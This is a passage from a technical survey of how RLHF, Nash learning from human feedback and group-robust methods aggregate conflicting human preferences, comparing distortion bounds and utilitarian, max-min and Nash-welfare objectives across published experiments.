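(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is close to η/2 when η is large. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority values one response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values that response at 0 and the others at a tiny amount. With the right group sizes, every pair of responses splits the population evenly. The minority's favourite has the highest average utility, but nothing in the comparisons distinguishes it from the rest.

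Collecting more comparisons per person would not lower this limit for RLHF or Nash learning from human feedback. The limit applies to any method that gives little probability to a response that loses every head-to-head vote, as both of these do. The bounds for particular methods are as follows.

| Method | Worst-case distortion without a KL limit | Worst-case distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
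| RLHF and direct preference optimization | At least about η, at most of order η² | Can grow exponentially with η, or without any bound if the responses in a pair are not drawn independently |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| Best guarantee any method can give, with one comparison per person | About η/2 | About η/2 |

Direct preference optimization has the same bounds as RLHF because the analysis assumes a model flexible enough to reach the optimum, where the two methods produce the same policy. The upper bound of order η² also assumes that the two responses in each pair are drawn independently.

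The size of these losses depends on η. Gölz and colleagues suggest a value by assuming that a person would choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time. The same calculation with other error rates gives a wide range of values.

| Chance of choosing the worst response over the best | η | Guarantee for Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
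| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

The guarantee gets worse when people choose more consistently, because their choices then show less about how strongly they feel. Someone who chooses A 60% of the time probably has a weak preference, but someone who always chooses A might care a little or a lot.

The exponential bound for RLHF comes from a mismatch between the responses people compared and those the model can write. In an example with three responses, almost everyone loves c, mildly likes a and gets nothing from b, while a tiny minority values only b. Nearly every comparison includes c, so the scores of a and b depend mostly on how often each beats c, and the minority's votes can put b ahead of a. But the starting model almost never writes c, and the KL limit prevents training from making c much more likely. That leaves a and b, and training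 selects b for its higher score, even though almost everyone prefers a.

Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the starting model writes the responses that people compare. This setup is common, but researchers who train a new model on PRISM or Community Alignment use responses that other models wrote. Community Alignment also generates its candidate responses together so that they differ, which violates the assumption of independent draws. The more reassuring η² bound may therefore not apply, though this doesn't show that RLHF performs badly on either dataset.

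In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues return to this mismatch and analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the scores can be. They reach a more favourable view of RLHF, which they call "a decent utilitarian aligner" in their subtitle. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

### Nash learning from human feedback

RLHF scores each response on its own. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) instead train a model to predict how often people would prefer one response to another. They then look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. With a fixed set of responses, this matches a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which may select a mixture of responses rather than a single winner.

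Mixtures matter when majorities form a cycle. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three types of people are equally common, and two-thirds of choices favour y₂ over y₁, y₁ over y₃, and y₃ over y₂. Nash learning gives each response a probability of one-third. If the first type becomes slightly rarer, RLHF without a KL penalty always produces y₁, and if slightly more common, it always produces y₂. The Nash policy changes only slightly in either case.

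The proof that Nash learning has the best possible guarantee uses the same property. No other policy can beat the Nash policy, including the one with the highest average welfare. Gölz and colleagues place the logistic curve between two straight lines to convert this win rate into a statement about average utilities. The loss comes from the distance between the curve and the lines.

Nash learning has a good worst-case guarantee, but it is not a method for maximizing average welfare. In the 60–40 example, A wins 52% of comparisons, so without a KL penalty Nash learning always produces A, just as RLHF does. It has an advantage over RLHF only when there are three or more responses.

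Munos and colleagues also tested the method on summarizing text. PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, judged the summaries and preferred the best Nash variant to an RLHF baseline 60% of the time. It preferred a second variant 56% of the time, and the other variants did about as well as the baseline or worse. The researchers say they meant the experiment to show that the method is practical, not that it is superior. Because the only judge was a language model, the experiment also provides no evidence about how the method handles disagreement between people.

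### Recovering the average with the sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* proposes a way to recover the average ranking from pooled comparisons by assuming that individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for everyone who likes a response more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less by the same amount. Strong preferences on one side then balance those on the other, so the response that wins more than half of the choices also has the higher average utility.

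The method therefore uses only which response wins each comparison, not by how much. Ordinary reward training penalizes a wrong prediction more heavily when the model was confident. The sign estimator gives every wrong prediction the same penalty, to find the scores that agree with as many choices as possible. This penalty is hard to minimize because it jumps between two values, so the paper replaces the jump with a smooth curve that becomes steeper during training. The rest of the RLHF procedure stays the same, and the method needs no record of who gave which label.

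The sign estimator's weakness is its symmetry assumption, which fails when a mild majority faces a strongly opposed minority. In the 60–40 example it would select A, just like pooled training, and it would also fail in the paper's own 70–30 example. It can help when one set of parameters must fit many comparisons at once, because ordinary training may then get some pairs wrong even though the majority is right about each of them.

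The paper tests the method on 200 simulated Americans. Each is a "digital twin", a description of a real person built from their answers to about 500 survey questions. The researchers gave these descriptions to GPT-4o-mini and recorded how likely each twin was to prefer one response over the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They fitted a preference vector to each twin and treated the mean of the 200 vectors as the true average. They then tried to recover this average from simulated individual choices.

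With about 200,000 simulated choices, ordinary reward training produced a vector 63 degrees from the true average, and the sign estimator reduced this to about 41 degrees. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 11.6% to 8.2%. When the researchers multiplied the variation between twins by twelve, the share fell from 18.2% to 11.2%. The simulated preferences did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method doesn't depend on perfect symmetry.

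The researchers also tried the clustering algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues, which uses records of who made each choice. Two clusters improved on ordinary training, but three or five did worse than two, and the sign estimator beat them all. Clustering could probably do better on real data, because each simulated user supplied only five comparisons, far fewer than a typical participant in PRISM or Community Alignment.

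These results show that the method can work on mild, simulated disagreement. Two randomly chosen twins differed by only about 10 percentage points, on average, in their chance of preferring a response. The error rates also don't measure lost welfare, since ranking two nearly equal responses in the wrong order barely lowers welfare.

### Whether the worst cases predict real losses

The worst-case populations are very unusual. They require a small group with intense preferences, a majority that barely cares, and group sizes that almost exactly hide this difference. Losses may be much smaller in other populations. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) simulated noiseless choices from people's ratings of four coffees. The theory gives no finite guarantee for noiseless choices, but even the worst-served group had an average distortion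 of only 1.28 under Nash learning.

However, preferences between coffees may not resemble preferences between answers about religion. The same paper's test on language model responses used ratings generated by another model. *The Sign Estimator* also used simulated people, and Gölz and colleagues ran no experiments. None of these papers measures how much average welfare people lose when a developer pools their real judgments of language model responses.

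Comparisons alone could not settle the matter, because distortion is a ratio and depends on where zero utility lies. In the 60–40 example, distortion is 1.11 if each group's less-preferred response has zero utility. If every response were worth ten points more, the same choices and the same 0.1-point loss would give a distortion of 1.01. Community Alignment records choices without ratings, so researchers must estimate people's utilities with a model before comparing pooled and utilitarian rules on it, and the results depend on that model's assumptions.

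PRISM's ratings allow a more direct but partial test. A researcher could convert the ratings into choices between the 21 models, fit one pooled Bradley-Terry model, and check whether the language model it ranks first also has the highest average rating. The difference in average rating between the top-ranked and highest-rated models would show how much pooling loses when the options are existing models, provided that people use the slider in similar ways. The test wouldn't cover a new policy trained on the pooled rewards, where the exponential losses could arise. Measuring those losses would require the same range of people to rate the new policy's responses.

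## The case for protecting the worst-off group

A developer who could measure average welfare exactly might still choose not to maximize it. In the worked example with a 70% majority, policy A had the highest average even though it gave the majority 10 and the minority only 1. A utilitarian accepts this because the majority's gain is larger than the minority's loss. An egalitarian objects that the gain goes to different people, so it doesn't compensate anyone in the minority.

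### The egalitarian argument

The best-known version comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would have in it. Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment to argue for maximizing average welfare, by giving each person an equal chance of occupying every position. Rawls thought people in this situation would have no basis for assigning those chances. He argued that judging each option by its worst outcome is reasonable when the chooser can't estimate probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and might face an unacceptable outcome under the other options.

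Whether these conditions hold for a language model depends on what people disagree about. People can accept an answer that is longer than they would like, but a model that routinely demeans a group's religion or gives its members worse medical advice might be unacceptable. Rawls also meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, and measured people's positions by goods such as rights and income. Applying max-min to reward scores extends the principle to how well people's preferences are satisfied, which is much harder to compare between people.

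Harsanyi replied in 1975 that someone who followed the rule in daily life would turn down a far better job in another city because the flight there might crash. When the rule is applied to groups, even the smallest gain to the worst-off group justifies any loss to the others, as long as none of them falls below that group.

Chakraborty and colleagues want a single model that serves diverse users without a bias against minorities. They take the egalitarian rule from Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* and state it as maximizing the minimum utility of all individuals.

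Protecting the worst-off group also has a practical justification that does not depend on a theory of justice. A developer often doesn't know which groups will use the model most, and the mix of annotators may not match the mix of users. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* minimizes the largest group loss. This is the same as minimizing the average loss under the least favourable mix of groups, because average loss is highest when all the users come from the worst-served group.

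### The gap that a single reward leaves

Chakraborty and colleagues begin with a lower bound on how poorly pooled training serves a subgroup. Suppose 80% of the feedback comes from a majority that chooses response A over B 90% of the time, and 20% comes from a minority that chooses A only 10% of the time. The pooled reward model predicts that people choose A 74% of the time, which is 16 percentage points too low for the majority and 64 points too high for the minority.

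The general result follows the same pattern. It measures the difference between two groups by the total variation distance between their choice probabilities, which is 0.8 in this example. For a group u that supplies a share η of the feedback, let ε be the distance from u to some other group j, minus the largest distance from any remaining group to j. The bound applies when ε is positive, which means that u differs from j more than any other group does. With only two groups, ε is simply the distance between them. If rewards are linear in features of the responses, and no feature vector is longer than D, then

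distance between the pooled and the group's own reward parameters ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D

The mismatch grows as the group becomes more distinctive and as its share of the feedback shrinks.

A second theorem converts this mismatch into lost welfare. It compares the group's score, including the KL penalty, under the pooled policy with its score under a policy trained for that group alone:

gap ≥ (λ / 64β²L) × ε(1 − η) / D²

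Here β is the strength of the KL penalty, and λ measures how well the features distinguish responses. L is the reciprocal of the smallest probability that the policies give to any response. The last step of the proof substitutes the first bound into a squared term but leaves ε(1 − η) unsquared, which appears to be an error. In the 80–20 example, squaring this factor reduces it from 0.64 to about 0.41 for the minority, so the guaranteed gap is smaller than the published formula gives.

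Chakraborty and colleagues' impossibility result shows only that the gap is above zero. A language model gives almost any particular long response a tiny probability, which makes L enormous and the guaranteed gap very small. If two groups have different ideal policies, no single policy can match both, so max-min training must also leave a gap for at least one of them. The theorem therefore explains why small, distinctive groups lose most from pooling, but it doesn't establish that max-min is the right remedy.

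### How MaxMin-RLHF trains a policy

MaxMin-RLHF first learns several reward models and then trains one policy on them.

The clustering procedure described earlier produces one reward model per cluster. It is a form of expectation-maximization, in which the expectation step assigns people to reward models and the maximization step refits the models. For each reward model, the algorithm multiplies the probabilities the model gives to a person's choices, then assigns the person to the model with the largest product. For example, if one model gives a person's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the product is 0.34. If another gives them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, the product is 0.15, so the person joins the first model's cluster. Many versions of expectation-maximization allow partial membership, but this one puts each person entirely in one cluster.

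The policy update then repeats a short cycle:

1. Score the current policy with every cluster's reward model.
2. Find the cluster with the lowest average score.
3. Adjust the policy to raise that cluster's score, with the usual KL penalty, using proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

After enough updates for one cluster, another may have the lowest score, and training switches to it regardless of the clusters' sizes.

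The cycle compares scores from separately trained reward models, but the Bradley-Terry model does not set a zero point for those scores. If the minority's scores were all ten points too high, training might serve only the majority. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) acknowledge this problem in *SharedRep-RLHF* and make the groups' scores mathematically comparable by assuming that rewards are linear in known features. This assumption provides no evidence that two groups with equal scores are equally satisfied.

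### Tests with constructed minorities

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which wrote film reviews from prompts in the IMDb dataset. They simulated the preference data without human annotators, assigning 80% of the comparisons to a majority group and 20% to a minority. The majority chose the review that a sentiment classifier rated more positive, and the minority always chose the shorter one.

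With a single reward model, GPT-2 learned to write positive reviews but not short ones, whereas with MaxMin-RLHF its reviews were both positive and short. This shows that MaxMin-RLHF can recover a preference lost in pooling, but the test was easy. The majority was indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment, so a short, positive review could satisfy both. No single answer could do the same for groups that want opposite answers to a question about abortion.

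The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated all the annotators, following a one-sentence instruction that defined each group's preference. There were three pairs of groups. In the first pair, one group preferred answers that an elementary school student could understand, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could. The second pair was split between concise and very informative answers, and the third between friendly, funny answers and unfriendly ones. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing.

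For the first pair, the researchers varied the groups' relative sizes and measured how often a single reward model predicted their choices correctly. With equal groups, it was right 67% of the time for the group that wanted simple answers and 70% for the group that wanted expert ones. When the simple-answer group was twice as large as the expert-answer group, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 49%, about as good as guessing. At ten to one, it was 42%. Accuracy for the larger group was 73% at two to one and 72% at ten to one, so it did not improve as the minority's accuracy fell further.

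The researchers then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. The table shows win rates in percent, with the first group's rate listed first.

| Tastes of the two groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, first group ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple / expert | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Concise / informative | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
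| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The max-min runs apparently used equal numbers of users from each group, so the fair comparison is between MaxMin-RLHF and pooled training on equal groups. In that comparison, max-min raises the worse-served group's win rate by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points, a much smaller advantage than in the last column. With 50 prompts, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 14 points. The experiment gives good evidence that pooling serves a small group poorly, but only weak evidence that max-min does better, and it doesn't test max-min on a small group.

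It's also surprising that one policy beat the original model both for people who want friendly answers and for people who want unfriendly ones. Some of the improvement probably came from qualities that GPT-4 rewarded in both roles.

"Minority" has several meanings in this work. In the experiments, it is the group with fewer comparisons. In the proof of the lower bound, it is the group whose preferences are furthest from everyone else's, whatever its size. The policy update favours whichever group has the lowest score, which could be the largest group. The same group fits all of these meanings in the constructed examples, but may not in real data. Older people, for instance, might make up many of a model's users but few of its annotators, and be no harder to satisfy than anyone else.

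### Shifting training weight to the group with the largest loss

Group robust preference optimization builds on direct preference optimization, so it needs no separate reward models.

The algorithm gives each group a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At each step, it draws one comparison from a group and calculates the loss, which measures how badly the policy predicts that comparison. It multiplies the group's weight by an amount that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales all the weights, and updates the policy in proportion to the group's new weight. Groups whose losses stay high therefore gain influence on training. A correction for group size prevents groups with little data from counting for less. For convex losses, which include those that arise when a developer retrains only the model's last layer, *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* proves that the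 largest group loss approaches its minimum at a rate proportional to 1/√T after T steps.

The paper compares the robust method with a simpler correction that weights each comparison in inverse proportion to its group's size. On simulated groups that differed in size but had similar responses to learn from, the simpler correction performed nearly as well as the robust method. When the groups were equally large but differed in how hard their preferences were to learn, the simpler correction had no effect, while the robust method still reduced the largest loss. A developer whose only problem is uneven recruitment may therefore not need a max-min objective.

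The test on real opinions used GlobalOpinionQA and Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model from Google. The training data covered 572 questions with answers from Nigeria, 570 from Egypt, 376 from India, 309 from China and 712 from Japan. For each question, the researchers treated the country's most popular option as the winner and another, randomly drawn option as the loser. They trained the model with ordinary and robust versions of identity preference optimization, a related method that uses a squared loss. Averaged over five runs, the robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country, and a smaller gap between the best- and worst-served countries. The paper charts these results but doesn't state the size of the improvement in its text.

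The two countries that gained weight were the ones the model already predicted worst near the start of training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these are Egypt and Japan, which have more data than India or China. The paper attributes their high losses to the base model, not to a shortage of examples.

The experiment uses real opinions, but it differs from the aggregation problem in two ways. It treats the most popular option as the winner, so a country that splits 51 to 49 looks the same as one that is nearly unanimous. More importantly, the prompt includes the country, so the model can give Nigerians and Japanese people different answers to the same question. The paper proves that max-min and ordinary training on the same rewards have the same best policy when the prompt includes group labels and the policy is flexible enough to reach the optimum. Reweighting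 can help only because a real model has limited capacity and training time. The results therefore show how to divide training effort between countries, but they do not show how to write one answer for all of them.

The paper also warns that the method has little advantage when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn, and that it can reduce average performance. It proposes a compromise that minimizes

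(1 − χ) × weighted average loss + χ × largest group loss

with χ between 0 and 1. With two groups that count equally in the average and χ = 0.5, the worse-served group's loss has a total weight of 0.75 instead of 1. How to choose χ remains open.

### A large loss need not mean neglect

Unpredictable choices raise a group's loss however well the policy fits the group. Suppose a group's members split evenly on every comparison, because they disagree with one another or click carelessly. Under the logistic loss used in direct preference optimization, no policy can reduce this group's average loss below log 2, or 0.69. A second group chooses the same response 90% of the time, so its loss could be as low as 0.33, but under the current policy it is 0.60. The second group is the neglected one, because better training could nearly halve its loss. But the algorithm shifts weight to the first group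 because its loss is larger, even though the extra weight achieves nothing there.

The shift can become extreme because the weights depend on accumulated losses. With a step size of 0.01, if the two losses stayed at 0.69 and 0.60, the first group's weight would grow to about 90 times the second's after 5,000 steps.

Brodkey and colleagues point out that minimizing the largest loss doesn't control how far each group is from its own optimum, so a group whose loss is below the maximum may still have much to gain. A researcher should therefore estimate how consistent each group's labels are before using group robust preference optimization on a preference dataset. Repeated judgments of the same responses would help, and Community Alignment's shared prompts show at least how much a group's members disagree with one another. A developer might still reasonably want to devote more effort to a divided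 group, for example by offering its members different responses, which putting extra weight on the same comparisons can't achieve.

### When the worst-off group has few annotations

Max-min training gives full priority to the group with the lowest estimated reward, even if the estimate comes from very few comparisons. If that group is a small minority, training may therefore optimize the policy for preferences the group doesn't have.

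Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the IMDb experiment with several minority shares from 1% to 20%. As in the original, the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. As the minority's share shrank, MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse and fell further behind a policy trained on the true rewards. The minority's scores came close to the majority's only when its share reached about 20%. Chakraborty and colleagues had tested the method with a 20% minority, which is about the smallest share for which it works well.

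MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model only to that group's comparisons, so the bound on the model's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a 1% minority supplies 100 and a 20% minority supplies 2,000, which makes the smaller group's error bound about 4.5 times as large. The bound depends on the number of comparisons rather than the group's share of the dataset, so a 1% minority in a much larger dataset could be easy to learn from.

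PRISM's 31 Muslim participants make up about 2% of its sample. At the median rate per person, they would supply roughly 600 comparisons, and the five Hindu participants would supply fewer than 100. Protecting the worst-off religious group would mean relying on these few people's choices. Max-min between countries is more feasible on Community Alignment, where even the smallest balanced sample, the 225 French annotators, would supply about 15,000 comparisons at the median rate.

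The proposed remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that groups judge responses by some of the same traits. It learns these traits from everyone's comparisons and gives each group its own weights on them. Each group's reward parameters are θᵤ = Bwᵤ, where the matrix B has one column for each shared trait and wᵤ contains the group's weights, which are non-negative and add up to 1. A small group's comparisons then have to determine only a few weights, as in the shared-features approach that Park and colleagues use for individuals. The policy still maximizes the lowest group reward, minus a penalty for responses whose rewards are uncertain.

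Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound for each group that shrinks as the whole dataset grows, however little the group itself contributes. This seems too strong, because if a group supplied no comparisons, its weights would be undetermined no matter how much other people's data revealed about the traits.

They tested the remedy on two tasks, again with simulated groups. On IMDb, the majority now wanted short reviews, while the minority's score gave 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the majority's score was 80% brevity and 20% correctness, and the minority's was 20% correctness and 80% Socratic style, which means answering through guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score. A max-min policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on IMDb and 0.41 on GSM8K.

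| Minority's share | IMDb, MaxMin-RLHF | IMDb, SharedRep-RLHF | GSM8K, MaxMin-RLHF | GSM8K, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | **0.69** | 0.24 | **0.31** |
| 5% | 0.63 | **0.69** | 0.14 | **0.29** |
| 10% | 0.65 | **0.71** | 0.19 | **0.29** |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | **0.32** | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | **0.72** | **0.30** | 0.27 |

Sharing traits helped at every reported level on IMDb, and on GSM8K when the minority's share was 10% or less. MaxMin-RLHF did better at 15% and 20%. Once a group has enough data for its own reward model, a limited set of shared traits may prevent an accurate fit. The GSM8K results are erratic. MaxMin-RLHF did better for the minority at 1% than at 5%, and SharedRep-RLHF did slightly worse as the minority's share grew. Differences between training runs may partly explain this.

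The simulated groups also suited the method because they shared preferences. In the longer 2025 version of the paper, Mukherjee and colleagues point out that both IMDb groups value brevity, and that their method is designed to exploit this. Both GSM8K groups value correctness. Real groups probably share some preferences too, such as a dislike of rambling or irrelevant answers. But a group with few annotators and its own standards for judging responses would benefit least, and it may be the group that most needs protection.

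Developers also need data to identify which group is worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate how many comparisons are enough. This number grows with the inverse fourth power of the gap between the worst-off group and the next, so halving the gap can multiply it by 16. They measure the gap by how widely each group's ideal policy spreads its probability over responses, and state that the worst-off group has the widest spread. This can't be true in general, because adding ten points to all of one group's rewards leaves its ideal policy unchanged but may stop it from being the worst off. Even if it were true, noisy labels would again be a problem. Careless choices look like weak preferences, which produce a widely spread ideal policy, so a developer could mistake the group with the noisiest labels for the worst off.

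### Comparing each group with its own best outcome

Max-min compares groups with one another, but an alternative is to compare each group's utility with the highest it could have had. Suppose the best available policy for one group would give it a utility of 4, because its members dislike most of what language models write, and the best policy for another would give it 10. Policy D gives both groups 4. Policy E gives the first group 3.6 and the second 9. Max-min selects D, although the first group gains only 0.4 over E and the second loses 5. Under E, each group gets 90% of its highest possible utility, while under D the first gets 100% and the second 40%.

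The relative standard avoids sacrificing other groups for one that is hard to please. It also deals with the noisy-label problem, because it measures each group's outcome against the best achievable for that group. But if none of the candidate responses suits a group, a policy can get a perfect score while serving that group poorly. Someone who wants religious comfort and sees only secular responses would count as well served. A developer could combine the two ideas by maximizing average welfare subject to a minimum for each group, which resembles the harm floors that researchers have tried on Community Alignment.

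Brodkey and colleagues use the relative standard in groupwise learning from human feedback. They measure each group's distortion against that group's own best fixed mixture of responses. Groups can overlap, so one person may count as a woman, a parent and someone over 65. Training a separate policy for every combination would need up to 2ᴷ policies for K groups, and most would have very little data to learn from.

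Their algorithm instead maintains one mixture of responses for each group. It serves each person a weighted blend of the mixtures for all their groups. After the person compares two responses, the algorithm updates the mixtures and weights for all those groups. The final policy averages the policies from all the rounds. With enough data, no fixed mixture can beat this policy by more than a small margin when the members of any group compare their responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gives every group the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning from human feedback gives the whole population.

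The guarantee improves when a group's members agree. If nearly all of them share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. This is a reason to define groups by shared taste where possible, since people of the same age or gender may not agree on much. Small groups remain a problem, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from the group.

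The main test used the coffee ratings mentioned earlier, which came from 3,369 people. The researchers defined six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They simulated one comparison for each person in the training data and measured welfare using the ratings of people left out of that data. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group.

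| Method | Worst-group distortion, coffee | Worst-group distortion, synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | **1.08** | **1.07** |
| Same algorithm, one policy for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of each option, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

On coffee, a distortion of 1.28 means the worst-served group got roughly 78% of the welfare it could have had, and 1.08 means roughly 93%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in distortion between groupwise and Nash learning runs from 0.15 to 0.25. Serving a coffee at random protected the worst-served group better than either method that learned one policy for everyone. Those two methods raised average welfare overall but lowered it for several groups.

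The researchers describe the study as exploratory. They chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, and included some with unusual preferences, so the benefit could be smaller for groups chosen in advance. In the second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Two of the answers were wrong, which helps explain why choosing at random did so badly.

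Groupwise learning also solves an easier problem than max-min, because it can give different groups different responses. If two equally large groups want opposite answers, any single policy gives them an average of half their best possible welfare, while a policy that varies by group can give both everything they want. In the second row of the table, the same algorithm does little better than Nash learning when it must use one policy for everyone, so almost all of the improvement comes from treating groups differently. An assistant with user accounts could use the method if it had data on which groups each person belonged to and the person accepted being treated accordingly. A developer who must choose one default answer would still have to decide whose preferences should prevail. Even with accounts, a developer might not want to personalize every answer, because a group that preferred one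 of the wrong explanations of the blue sky would be more likely to get it.

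## The case for Nash welfare and proportional representation

Nash welfare falls between the average, which ignores who gains, and max-min, which counts only the worst-off. It compares proportional gains and losses, so if two groups count equally, doubling one group's utility exactly offsets halving the other's. A large enough gain for the better-off group can outweigh a loss for the worse-off one.

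A policy that leaves any group with zero utility has zero Nash welfare, however much the other groups gain. Nash welfare also rises whenever some groups gain and none lose. Max-min, by contrast, scores a policy that gives two groups 5 points each the same as one that gives them 9 and 5.

Nash welfare comes from bargaining theory. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash considered parties who each receive some fallback utility if they reach no agreement. His solution maximizes the product of their gains over these fallbacks. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) lists the requirements that characterize it. The solution must treat the parties symmetrically and not depend on the scale of each party's utilities. No other available outcome can be better for someone and worse for nobody, and removing an option that wasn't chosen must not change the choice.

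*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives another reason to take Nash's solution seriously. If two parties take turns proposing a split, their agreement approaches that solution as they become more patient. However, what people would agree to isn't always fair. In one of the paper's examples, two people divide a pie, and Nash's solution gives a third to the person who values each extra slice less than the last and two-thirds to the other.

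### Multi-party RLHF

Zhong and colleagues built Nash welfare into RLHF in a method they first circulated in March 2024 and have since revised. They call it multi-party RLHF, where a party is a person or group whose comparisons carry its label. The method has four steps:

1. Fit a reward model for each party, with the party's own weights on a short list of r shared features.
2. Around each party's estimated weights, mark out the range of other weights that the data have not ruled out.
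3. For each candidate policy, calculate each party's utility under the least favourable weights in its range.
4. Choose the policy with the largest geometric mean of these cautious utilities.

Suppose a policy has an estimated utility of 6 for each of two parties, but the true figure could be as low as 5.5 for one and 3 for the other, which supplied few comparisons. Its cautious Nash welfare, which uses these lower limits, is √(5.5 × 3), or about 4.1. A policy with an estimated utility of 5 and a lower limit of 4.5 for each party would be chosen instead, because its cautious Nash welfare is 4.5. Using lower limits makes training less likely to optimize for a badly estimated reward, which was the weakness of MaxMin-RLHF with very small groups, but it gives the developer no new information about what the small group wants.

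The paper also bounds how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best possible Nash welfare. With M parties who each supply n comparisons, and d features before the method shortens the list, the shortfall is at most a constant times

C* × √[(r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n]

C* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy's responses, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per party halves the bound.

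The bound has the same form for the average or the minimum as for the geometric mean. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the choice of objective mainly affects what the policy is optimized for, not how hard the rewards are to learn. But bounds of the same form don't make the resulting policies equally reliable, because Nash welfare magnifies errors in the estimated utilities of badly served groups. Under policy A in the earlier example, which gives a 70% majority 10 and a 30% minority 1, a small error in the minority's utility changes Nash welfare five times as much as it changes the weighted mean. Zhong and colleagues avoid extreme cases by adding a constant to every reward, which keeps all utilities well above zero.

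The experiments in the latest version are simulations without a language model. In the main simulation, 24 parties in three equal clusters judge nine responses to each of three prompts. Half of the parties supply between 150 and 3,000 comparisons each, and the other half supply twice as many. At every sample size, the method comes closer to the best possible Nash welfare than pooled training or separate reward models for each party. Sharing features makes the rewards more accurate. With 150 comparisons, the average error is 0.40, compared with 0.62 for separate models. Pooled training still falls well short of the best possible Nash welfare even with the most data.

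The Nash policy also achieves higher average and minimum utility than pooling. But the researchers didn't train policies to maximize either of those, so the experiment doesn't compare the three objectives.

The paper's reward values show how the objectives would differ. Each of the three clusters has a favourite response to every prompt, and all of them mildly like a bland alternative. The policy with the highest Nash welfare gives each cluster its favourite on one of the three prompts, which is at least as good for every cluster as always giving the bland response. The policy with the highest average utility gives the same cluster its favourite on all three prompts.

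### Changing the scale and the zero point

Zhong and colleagues prefer Nash welfare partly because it doesn't depend on the scale of each party's utilities. The table shows a test of this on the three-policy example, changing the minority's utilities in two ways that preserve its ranking of the policies. Each cell lists the scores of policies A, B and C in order, with the highest in bold.

| Minority's utilities | Weighted mean | Weighted Nash welfare | Minimum |
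|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 1, 4, 5 | **7.3**, 6.1, 5.0 | 5.01, **5.92**, 5.00 | 1, 4, **5** |
| Multiplied by 10: 10, 40, 50 | 10.0, 16.9, **18.5** | 10.00, **11.81**, 9.98 | **10**, 7, 5 |
| Increased by 10: 11, 14, 15 | **10.3**, 9.1, 8.0 | **10.29**, 8.62, 6.95 | **10**, 7, 5 |

Multiplying the minority's points by 10 changes the policy with the highest mean from A to C, because those points now dominate the total. The max-min choice changes from C to A, because the majority now has the lower utility under B and C. The Nash welfare choice is still B, because every policy's score rises by the same factor of about 2. Policy A no longer has the highest mean once the multiplier exceeds about 2.3.

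In real data, a group with careless annotators appears to have weak preferences, so it counts for too little in the average. Nash welfare corrects for this if the careless choices have shrunk the group's utilities toward the correct zero point.

Adding 10 points does not change the option with the highest mean, which is A, but it changes the option with the highest Nash welfare from B to A. Moving from B to A now reduces the minority's utility by 21%, compared with 75% before. Adding about 1.3 points would have been enough to change the Nash welfare result. Zhong and colleagues report that, among the p-means, only Nash welfare selects the same option regardless of each party's scale, and only the average does so regardless of each party's zero point.

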